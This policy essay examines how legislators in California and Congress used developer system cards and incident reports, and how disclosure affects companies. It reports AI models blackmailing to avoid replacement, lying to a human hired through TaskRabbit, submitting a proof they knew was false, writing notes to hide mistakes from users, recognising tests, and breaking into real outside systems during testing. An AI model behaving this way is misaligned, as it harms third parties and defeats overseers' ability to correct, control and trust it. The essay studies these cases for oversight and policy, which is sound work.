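# How lawmakers use AI developers' reports of model misbehavior, and whether mandatory reporting levels the field

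## What do AI developers publish about their models' misbehavior?

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It covers what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what problems turned up in testing. Those problems include misbehavior, which means conduct that the developer did not intend and would not approve, such as deceiving the people who operate the model or acting outside the limits they set. Developers also report misbehavior in research papers, blog posts and, more recently, separate incident reports.

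For years, AI developers published findings about their models' misbehavior without any law requiring it, and lawmakers and regulators began to quote those findings. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers of the models trained with the most computing power to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about certain serious incidents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that a system card can serve as the published report. This raises the questions of what officials do with the findings that developers disclose, and whether a legal duty to disclose makes it safe for a developer to be candid when a frank company can look worse than a silent one.

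### System cards before the mandates

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea that developers should attach to each model a standard record of its intended uses and measured performance. Buyers could then compare models, and policymakers would know what to ask about them. The paper used modest examples, such as a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes the cards as a page or two long.

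The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, models released in May 2025, ran to 120 pages. That was nearly three times the length of its predecessor, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *System Card* (2025). Anthropic's card covers refusals of harmful requests, attacks that hide instructions in web pages, and knowledge useful for building weapons. For the first time, Anthropic also included a long assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model's aims and conduct match what its developer wants.

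Developers write their own system cards. For Opus 4, Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team tested dangerous capabilities, a second internal team criticized its report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for safety policy decided what level of safeguards the model needed. Anthropic also hired an outside organization, Apollo Research, to test an early version for sabotage and deception, and published Apollo's summary, including its advice not to deploy that version. A card can therefore include unfavorable outside evidence, but the company that sells the model chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish.

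Anthropic says it documents its results for transparency and to improve its safety processes. The card also warns customers who build products on Opus 4 that the model, given access to a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative", may lock users out of systems or email the press and the police about wrongdoing it thinks it has found. OpenAI said in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) that it publishes such findings to inform researchers, other developers, policymakers and the public. In a passage quoted in Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data*, the company argues that another developer may meet the same problem when its own systems reach a similar level.

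A company that publishes voluntarily can publish late or not at all. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI both drew criticism for delayed or missing model cards in the months before the Opus 4 release.

### Three kinds of finding

Published findings differ in how the behavior came to light, and that affects what a number can tell a reader.

Some behavior appears because testers built a situation to provoke it. In one test, an early version of Opus 4 was given standing instructions to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and it looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. The rates in these tests depend heavily on how strongly testers provoke the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute scores from its automated audits, in which one model plays the user and tries to draw bad conduct out of another, depend on a "largely-arbitrary" choice of instructions. It says comparisons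 between models that went through the same audit should still be informative.

Developers also report misbehavior that they weren't specifically looking for. While reviewing samples from Opus 4's training, Anthropic found a case in which staff had accidentally asked the model to prove a false theorem. In its private reasoning, the model found a counterexample and wrote that it was certain the theorem was false, but it then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. OpenAI released six reports of misbehavior from training and testing with its September 2026 framework. One concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, which writes summaries of its work so that it can resume long tasks. Some of these summaries contained instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. OpenAI's monitoring found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from that model's training, compared with 0.27% for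 the later GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The summaries didn't come from tests designed to elicit this behavior, so the percentages are closer to a natural frequency, though in training rather than in customers' use. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports describe individual instances and do not show how common misalignment is, as Varghese notes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*.

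Developers also disclose incidents that affected outsiders. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing its transcripts, which covered more than 141,000 runs, until 23 July. Such incidents show that models can cause trouble outside staged scenarios, but how many the public hears about depends on how thoroughly developers search their own logs.

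Some incidents are hard to classify. In April 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that couldn't share files with each other put a workbook on the public internet and passed around the link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Nobody had provoked them, and the file left the company's systems, but the article identifies no one outside the company who was harmed.

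### The blackmail test of May 2025

The best-known example of misbehavior provoked in testing is the blackmail described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which lawmakers have since cited. Anthropic released that model in 2025 and has replaced it several times.

According to Anthropic, testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts), the testers told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They ran the scenario repeatedly and measured how often the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement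 went ahead.

The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, the widely quoted figure, when the emails described a new system that shared its values and was more capable. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't include that higher rate or the number of runs behind the 84%.

The most important fact for interpreting the rate is that the testers deliberately left Opus 4 only two options, blackmailing the engineer or accepting its replacement. Anthropic writes that the model strongly prefers to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, but the test ruled those out. The restriction does not excuse the result, because the model could always have accepted replacement, which was harmless, and it mostly did not. But a rate from this forced choice is weak evidence of how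 the model behaves when it has other options, as it usually does.

Anthropic also writes in the card that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model, though more common than in earlier models. The model nearly always described openly what it was doing, and the behavior did not seem to carry over to ordinary contexts. "Rare" is compatible with the 84% figure if the two have different denominators. Anthropic seems to mean that few situations bring out the behavior, but that it appears most of the time in a situation designed to bring it out. Anthropic concluded that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk, but acknowledged that a more capable model with wider access to tools implied some increase in risk. It also described the assessment as a first pilot.

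The headlines left out most of this. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* gave the 84% without the conditions, along with Apollo's remark that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Apollo was describing an early version. Anthropic later retrained the model, after discovering, among other things, that it had mistakenly left out a relevant training dataset. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model, and based its claim of improvement on similar scenarios of its own. The test returned to the news in February 2026, nine months after the blackmail result became public, when a clip of the company's UK policy chief describing the model's "extreme reactions" drew 3.7 million views, according to the blogger Tim Green in *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*.

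Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the company's later set of blackmail scenarios, where Opus 4 had resorted to it up to 96% of the time. These results call for caution, partly because a developer can train a model on scenarios close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero that way, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

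The other reason is that models increasingly recognize tests. In a passage of the Haiku 4.5 card that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report full results for these scenarios. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations. Anthropic also says, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use even when it does not mention the difference. If a model recognizes a test, finding no misbehavior in that test is weak evidence about how it would act in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing methods cannot yet rule out that a Claude model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

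System cards from 2026 still cover misbehavior, much of which now arises while models are doing work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "high-stakes misalignment risks" alongside chemical and biological weapons among the dangers the company must assess under its safety policy. According to ABP Live's *OpenAI Model Goes Rogue, Tells Future Self To Ignore Humans And Rules*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol documents invented research results, unauthorized access to credentials and other actions that went beyond what users had allowed. In follow-up research on simulated deployments, Anthropic describes agents that altered records or hid a change to code. These cases are less sensational than blackmail but closer to what customers use the models for.

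### The candor penalty

Suppose that two developers train models that behave identically. One builds and runs a blackmail test and publishes the result. The other doesn't run such a test, or runs it and does not publish the result. A reader who compares the two cards finds an alarming number in one and no blackmail result in the other, and may well conclude that the first developer's model is more dangerous. The candor penalty is the loss that a developer suffers because it reports problems that its rivals do not report. This loss may include bad press, lost customers or closer attention from officials.

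In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the ground that it was not a frontier model, according to Green. Anthropic later tested 16 models from several companies in a common version of the blackmail scenario. Green reports that Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did in the original scenario, but did in 12% of runs after a small change to it. Anyone who had taken the missing GPT-4.1 report as a good sign would have been badly wrong, and readers could not have told from a lack of published results which models would blackmail. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* records that Anthropic researcher Aengus Lynch protested on X that "It's not just Claude", but the figures that supported him came from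 Anthropic's tests rather than its rivals' own reports.

A fair comparison of two developers' models requires running the same tests on both. Anthropic and OpenAI tried this in 2025, when each examined the other's models. Anthropic ran one set of evaluations on four OpenAI models and on its own Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and both companies relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests. System cards don't allow this kind of comparison because each developer picks its own tests. As late as September 2026, OpenAI said there was "no industry-wide framework with explicit standards" for disclosing misalignment, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express.

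It is hard to say how large the penalty is. The 2025 coverage brought Anthropic unflattering headlines, but these don't necessarily reduce sales, and a reputation for frankness may win over customers who buy on trust. Fortune covered the blackmail but also gave the company some credit, in the same article, for launching with a full safety report when others had not. It does seem clear that a developer could easily avoid the penalty by leaving the blackmail test out of its program, since nobody reading its safety report would know.

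## How have lawmakers used developers' test findings?

In California, lawmakers turned to developers' findings after the governor asked for evidence. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made the developers of the largest models adopt safety protocols and hire outside auditors, with heavy penalties if a model caused death or serious damage. Newsom objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Developers hold most of the evidence about how the newest models behave, so when Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, part of the case for the bill came from documents they had published voluntarily.

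After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, relied on companies' reporting as evidence that the risks were growing. In a passage that the committee quotes, the group says that the leading laboratories have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The group also draws a lesson from the tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. If AI companies behave as tobacco companies did, they publish only some of what they know, and the evidence of growing risk comes mainly from the firms that withhold the least. The group still used the companies' findings, and it recommended more transparency.

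The group also advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. Findings of misbehavior help them do this. The committee argued that models acting with little or no human prompting could commit crimes, deceive users or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. Most of its evidence for this comes from experiments.

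### Two system cards in a bill analysis

The committee's staff wrote the analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Its passage on loss of control opens with a program that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was developing to play a boat-racing video game. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. The committee then lists four cases in which AI has shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". GPT-4 lied to a worker it was trying to hire. A model that testers were about to replace inserted its code into the computer meant for the new version. Models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program. The fourth, which the committee calls "an even more troubling case", is the blackmail test in the Claude 4 system card. The GPT-4 case also comes from a system card,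 and the other two come from outside researchers.

The committee described the blackmail test only briefly. It said that researchers told the model that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and that the model "indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer". The committee left out the conditions Anthropic had reported that qualify this result, including the instruction about the model's goals and the forced choice. It also made the result sound less alarming by omitting the 84% blackmail rate and by writing "indicated an intent" where Anthropic had written that the model attempted blackmail.

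A smaller inaccuracy is that the committee attributes the behavior to "Claude 4". The card covers two models, and Anthropic ran most of its alignment tests only on the more capable one, Opus 4. Where it did test Sonnet 4, that model tended to appear "much more robustly aligned". A legislator relying on the analysis would not know that the finding applied to only one of the two models.

The committee does tell its readers that all these behaviors occurred "in research settings", that experts disagree considerably about the risk of rogue or deceptive AI, and that the body of evidence is small though growing. This is fair, and more careful than many of the headlines were. But the committee doesn't say how much the researchers did to produce the behavior, so a reader could easily think they had simply watched the model misbehave.

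The committee's treatment of GPT-4 is harder to defend. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside group with access to early versions of the model. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. One task was to use TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get humans to complete simple tasks. In OpenAI's example, the model messages a worker and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asks whether it is a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model writes that it should not reveal that it is one and should make up an excuse. It then claims to have a vision impairment, and the worker solves the puzzle.

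The committee says GPT-4 "attempted to hire a human on TaskRabbit" to get past the puzzle, which makes the hiring sound like the model's own initiative, but OpenAI lists it among the tasks that ARC tested. The committee also omits ARC's overall finding that the model was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. That seems a serious omission, since the committee offered the case as a sign that AI can evade oversight. In the committee's defense, the finding was preliminary, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and never tested the version that OpenAI released, which had improvements in some of the relevant abilities. The lie also deceived a real person, whereas everyone at the company in the blackmail test was fictional.

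### The House hearing of June 2025

The blackmail test had reached Congress a few months earlier. On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition between the United States and the party, held a hearing on AI. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, was the first to mention the test, in his opening statement, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

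Clark told the committee that Claude had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios". He added that models from every major AI laboratory did similar things when tested, that Anthropic had produced the behavior in an "extreme experimental situation", and that nobody had yet seen it in the real world. He did not mention the 84% rate, the instruction about goals or the forced choice, though Anthropic had published these details a month before. They are also missing from his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). His general description of the test was accurate, and an opening statement has to be short, but it is not surprising that legislators repeated the finding without its details after the developer had left them out.

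Clark used the finding to make a point about China. American companies could manage such risks at home, he argued, but could not manage them in Chinese models. He made three requests:

- stronger export controls on advanced chips
- federal investment in testing AI models
- faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially the intelligence services

Only the second has much to do with the blackmail test. Clark wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to be able to test for both national security risks and "further afield risks like the blackmail example". Under the existing voluntary arrangement, Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to work with the institute but kept full control over whether and when to release a model. In an addendum to the testimony, Clark also asked for easier government purchasing and 50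 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027, and criticized the Chinese company DeepSeek for having published no policy on testing its models for dangerous behavior. But none of the written requests would have required American developers to publish anything.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was readier at this hearing to consider compulsory checks than Anthropic's witness, Clark. Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require verification by a third party, even if that party only checked a company against the company's own standards. Clark answered that it was too early. He said government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, and could then consider whether voluntary arrangements were enough. He had also told Representative André Carson that companies should go on sharing incident reports voluntarily. In another answer, though,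 he said that a federal framework could be built on transparency. Anthropic's support for SB 53 that September was compatible with his answer to Khanna, because the final bill required disclosure but not outside audits.

### What members of Congress did with the finding

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, praised Anthropic's model and also used a test result against it during his five minutes of questions. His staff had asked Claude to write a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia as a healthy lifestyle, and Claude had refused, while DeepSeek's model had complied. "That is how AI should work," Krishnamoorthi said of Claude's answer. He then turned to an experiment that Anthropic had released the week before, in which an AI named Alex learned that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He asked Clark to confirm that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had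 chosen to save itself and "essentially, kill the human".

Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme "edge-case scenarios" and publishes research on what they do. He then gave Krishnamoorthi the yes he wanted. The congressman did qualify the point with "in this case", but the transcript includes no further description of the setup and no figure for how often the behavior occurred. In his opening statement, before Clark testified, Krishnamoorthi had already announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require very advanced AI to be aligned with human values and to comply with laws that apply to people. He introduced that idea with a clip from *The Matrix* and a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. The test result gave him another argument for the bill.

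The exchange with Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, bears most directly on disclosure. Dunn took his account of the blackmail test from Clark's newsletter, Import AI, rather than from the system card. He was unsure at first which company's model was involved, and mentioned ChatGPT before Claude. He quoted a line in which the model tries to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". Anthropic mentions no such instruction in its description of the blackmail test, and the instruction it does report would, if anything, have encouraged the model to avoid being turned off. Dunn also said that Claude had made no apparent effort to verify the damaging information before using it.

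Dunn stressed that this was an experiment, but he then imagined his own computer turning on him and using his banking data, a scenario far beyond a staged test at a fictional company. He then asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

Clark told him that he shouldn't be, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with government bodies such as CAISI. He said the important thing was to maintain a culture of publishing among American companies and to study Chinese models for the same behavior. The public, he said, would hear about such problems in American models but not in Chinese ones.

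This is a strong argument for disclosure but a poor answer to Dunn's question. Publishing a problem lets other people work on it but does not make the model safer in the meantime. Clark also assumed that American companies would keep publishing, though he described no federal rule requiring it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown that someone could build such a hidden trigger into a model, and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to test a model for one. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better," and moved on to another witness.

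Later in the hearing, Clark brought up the blackmail himself when Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do AI research. Clark said nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. "Very occasionally" may reasonably describe the model's behavior overall, but a member who had read that the blackmail happened in 84% of test runs could have found the phrase puzzling, since nobody at the hearing explained the difference.

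The testimony clearly had some effect. Representative Dusty Johnson said that what members had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many" of them. His main concerns, though, were computing power and whether attention to safety would slow the United States down. Other members asked about chips, energy and jobs. The members had come to discuss a race with China, and the alarming evidence about AI became part of that discussion without changing its direction much.

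### The proposed freeze on state laws

In the same month, Amodei used the blackmail finding in a *New York Times* essay opposing a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Congress was debating such a freeze, and it came up at the hearing. Representative Darin LaHood asked the witnesses whether states' freedom to regulate would hold the country back. Clark said he wanted a federal framework and feared that without one an accident would lead to extreme overregulation. He told Representative Seth Moulton that without a federal framework, the country should keep the option of acting at the state level.

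A model that blackmails in a test gives some reason to have rules, but no reason to prefer state rules to federal ones. The case for state laws also depends on believing that Congress will not act soon enough. Clark expected "truly transformative technology" by the end of 2026, which left little time to wait for a federal law. Someone who accepted everything in the system card could still reasonably have supported the freeze, either because they doubted his forecast or because they worried mainly about companies having to comply with many different state laws. Another witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, acknowledged the force of that worry about compliance, though he too favored federal guardrails.

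### System cards as nutrition labels

In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, joined by James Lankford of Oklahoma and Chris Coons of Delaware, wrote to eight companies about the documents themselves. The letters went to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the companion-chatbot companies Luka and Character.AI. Britt's office announced them on 16 December in *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025).

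The senators were responding to reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children. They called system cards and similar reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and asked for commitments to timely, consistent disclosures around each release. They also wanted long-term research into how chatbots affect users' emotional wellbeing. Britt's office quotes no passages about misalignment tests such as the blackmail scenario, though the senators argued that companies that struggle with fairly well-understood risks may not cope with more complex ones.

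System cards lack the common format of nutrition labels, to which they have been compared. American law prescribes what food labels list and how, which lets shoppers compare two products. The senators asked for "improved public self-reporting", which would leave the writing to the companies, and they relied on requests rather than a new legal duty. Their announcement made the same appeal for better disclosure to all eight recipients, whether a company had already published a long account of its model's faults or very little.

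### Are the findings contrived?

One objection to using these findings in legislation is that the testers set up the behavior. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a blog post by a self-described layperson, makes this case about the TaskRabbit episode. According to ARC's own documentation, which the post cites, the testers had given the model the details of a debit card with a $250 balance. They first asked it to get a human to create an account with 2Captcha, the service the model mentioned to the worker, and send back the login.

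If that is right, the idea of involving a human came from the testers, not GPT-4. This undercuts the California committee's claim that the model tried to hire someone to evade a safeguard. It does less to undercut the claim that the model lied. In OpenAI's account, the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, and in that reasoning it decided to hide that it was a robot. OpenAI does not report that anyone told the model to lie.

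Anthropic itself disclosed the forced choice in the blackmail test, so critics do not need to search the documentation for it. Clark answered the objection by saying that the behavior is "emblematic of the kind of risk that powerful AI presents". The committee in Sacramento reasoned similarly that, although the behavior appeared in research settings, it raises concerns about what more autonomous systems might do in uncontrolled ones.

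The strength of this reply depends on what the finding is used to show. A contrived test is enough to show that a model is capable of blackmail or deception, but not that an ordinary user is likely to encounter such behavior. The committee's analysis mostly keeps to the first kind of claim, but Dunn's worry about his banking data depends on the second. The prediction that more autonomous models will run into similar situations on their own may well be correct, but it needs evidence from real use.

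The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill, but they did not dispute any test finding in the parts of their letter that the committee prints. They objected to the penalties, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, the whistleblower rules and the danger of exposing trade secrets. They also complained that the bill's revenue threshold left out small developers of potentially dangerous models, citing DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful one. They wanted changes to the bill but accepted its premise that some models pose catastrophic risks.

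Lawmakers also have some reason to treat the findings as marketing. Clark told Johnson that American companies compete on safety much as carmakers do with airbags and seat belts, and that safety was a way to increase America's dominance of the market. His written testimony, which includes the blackmail result, also promotes Claude Gov, a line of Anthropic models for national security agencies, and proposes an AI assistant for every government worker. A company that markets itself as careful benefits from showing that it looks for problems. But this is a reason to check its findings rather than reject them. Some checks existed, such as Apollo Research's harsh verdict on the early version of Opus 4, and two of the four cases in the committee's list did not come from a developer's public relations.

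### Effects on the bill and on the developer

It is hard to trace any line of SB 53 to a system card. The committee traces the bill's approach to SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report, and does not credit the Claude card with any of the bill's wording. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk does cover behavior that resembles the blackmail scenario. If the resulting harm is large enough, the definition includes a model that evades its developer's control and one that acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would count as extortion if a person did it.

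The closest thing to a direct link between test findings and legislation concerns models that a company uses internally. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk that such a model will get around oversight, and send summaries of their assessments to the state. To justify requiring the summaries, the committee quotes the working group's warning that sufficiently capable systems may develop deceptive behaviors and circumvent the mechanisms meant to keep them safe. Test findings make that warning plausible, but it is general, and the committee doesn't tie it to any particular experiment.

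One clause does show that the drafters considered elicited behavior. A model's deception of its developer can count as a reportable incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The blackmail test was such an evaluation, so the best-known finding in the debate would not itself have triggered a report.

The analysis does not show that the blackmail finding persuaded any legislator to support SB 53. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0, and the same Assembly committee had already approved an earlier version 10 to 0. The later amendments that the committee lists narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, and nothing in the list suggests that the finding made the bill stricter. The finding supported the premise that frontier models might escape control, which the bill's authors already accepted.

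The House hearing went fairly well for Anthropic. No member blamed the company for building a model that attempted blackmail. Khanna praised its "thoughtful approach to AI safety and jobs", and Dunn asked the witnesses to keep talking to Congress. The sharpest question to the company was unrelated to the test. Representative Ashley Hinson asked how it handled possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to the Biden administration and to the funder Open Philanthropy. But the hearing gives little evidence about whether candor hurts a company against its American rivals, because the comparison throughout was with DeepSeek, which Clark criticized for its lack of transparency and members attacked over censorship, user data and links to the Chinese state.

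The result was more mixed in Sacramento. Anthropic appears in the committee's analysis both as a supporter of the bill and as the source of its most troubling case, and the committee neither criticizes the company for the model's behavior nor credits it for reporting it. The analysis gives four cases of AI evading oversight. It names the models, GPT-4 and Claude 4, only in the two cases that come from the developers' own system cards. The two from outside studies refer to "an AI model" and "AI models". By then Clark had told Congress that every major laboratory's models behaved in similar ways, but the committee does not mention this.

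## How did officials respond when developers disclosed real incidents in 2026?

In June 2025, Clark told Congress that nobody had yet seen a model attempt blackmail outside an experiment. Officials had real incidents to deal with between July and September 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The models were in testing or training at the time, often with some safeguards switched off, and the affected organizations had no part in the tests.

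Officials therefore had to judge both the intrusion and how the company reported it. The companies differed considerably in how soon they disclosed the incidents and whether anyone pushed them to. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) and, for the Australian case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Google's dates come from Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*.

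| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | How it became public | Main official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July, with related activity from May | July, though there were warnings in June | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Letters from Congress and 15 state attorneys general; Alabama subpoena; Sen. Hawley's inquiry |
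| Anthropic's models at three organizations | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic published it on 30 July | Rep. Casar's letters; calls for hearings |
| Meta's model at one company | Unclear | Unclear | Press report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August | Sen. Blunt Rochester's letter |
| Google's model at three companies | May | By July | Press inquiry; Google confirmed it on 18 September | None in August, when officials did not yet know |
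| OpenAI's model at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September; the prime minister announced it later that month | Government taskforce; parliamentary hearing on 6 October |

### How the incidents came to light

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems. It told law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. The models were being tested on their hacking ability and had searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack on its systems by the time the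 two teams connected.

OpenAI released its account in stages. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also got into four accounts on other services, and into a few more during other tests. On 26 August it published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which said that the models had communicated through unauthorized channels and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

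OpenAI's first post led Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day had found the three incidents, which took place in six test runs. It notified the affected organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organizations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic's disclosure was therefore more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police. California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but whether it covered any of these incidents depends on its definition of a critical safety incident.

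Anthropic acted quickly once it looked, but the earliest intrusion dated from April. In its post, the company compared its incidents favorably with OpenAI's, writing that its own models had used an internet connection someone had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. However, it also reported facts that count against this reading, including that Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and continued the attack. In a follow-up, Anthropic reported that newer models behaved this way less often in a simulation of one incident, but still at "concerning rates".

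Meta's disclosure followed a leak. The Information, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems (Mann, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta confirmed the intrusion and blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic's models had also escaped from Irregular's test environment, through an open connection. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not say more about what its model had done, whereas Anthropic had described the data and login details its models took.

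Google said nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. On 18 September it confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran. According to Willison, Google had known since July. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it detected that the target was real. One of Anthropic's models had also stopped after detecting this, but Anthropic published the incident. By August, Google could see that three competitors were answering publicly for similar incidents.

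No regulator seems to have caught any of the incidents, as The Next Web wrote in August, but its claim that the company involved had disclosed every one itself is too generous. Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI did, and Meta confirmed a story that a reporter already had. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange messages, and in September three of those researchers reported an undisclosed attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

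### Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic

The best comparison of how officials treated OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the letters that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent to both companies on 10 August. The letters have much the same structure (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In each, Casar and his colleagues asked the company to release its logs, raised "potential negligence", called for hearings and federal guardrails, and set a deadline of 24 August. The letter to OpenAI had 23 numbered questions and 29 signatures, and the one to Anthropic had 17 questions and 22 signatures. Ro Khanna, who had praised Anthropic's approach to safety at the 2025 hearing, signed both.

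The difference may be partly due to the seriousness of the Hugging Face attack. The members may also have had more reporting to ask about in OpenAI's case, including on notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself. Little in the letters suggests that the members saw Anthropic's decision to search its own records as a reason for leniency. They asked whether Anthropic learned of the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to look, which Anthropic had already said in its post.

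The members also based several questions on Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic had reported that one model tried and failed to obtain money to complete its task. In their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the members asked how the model tried and how close it came. Anthropic had also argued that its models believed they were in a simulation, citing the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. The members pointed to Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behavior, and asked whether the company had any other evidence.

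This was a good question, and nobody could have asked it of a company that published neither the incident nor the research. It also shows why the candor penalty is hard to measure. A detailed report gives officials more to ask about, but detailed questions are a reasonable response, and companies publish partly so that other people can check their reasoning.

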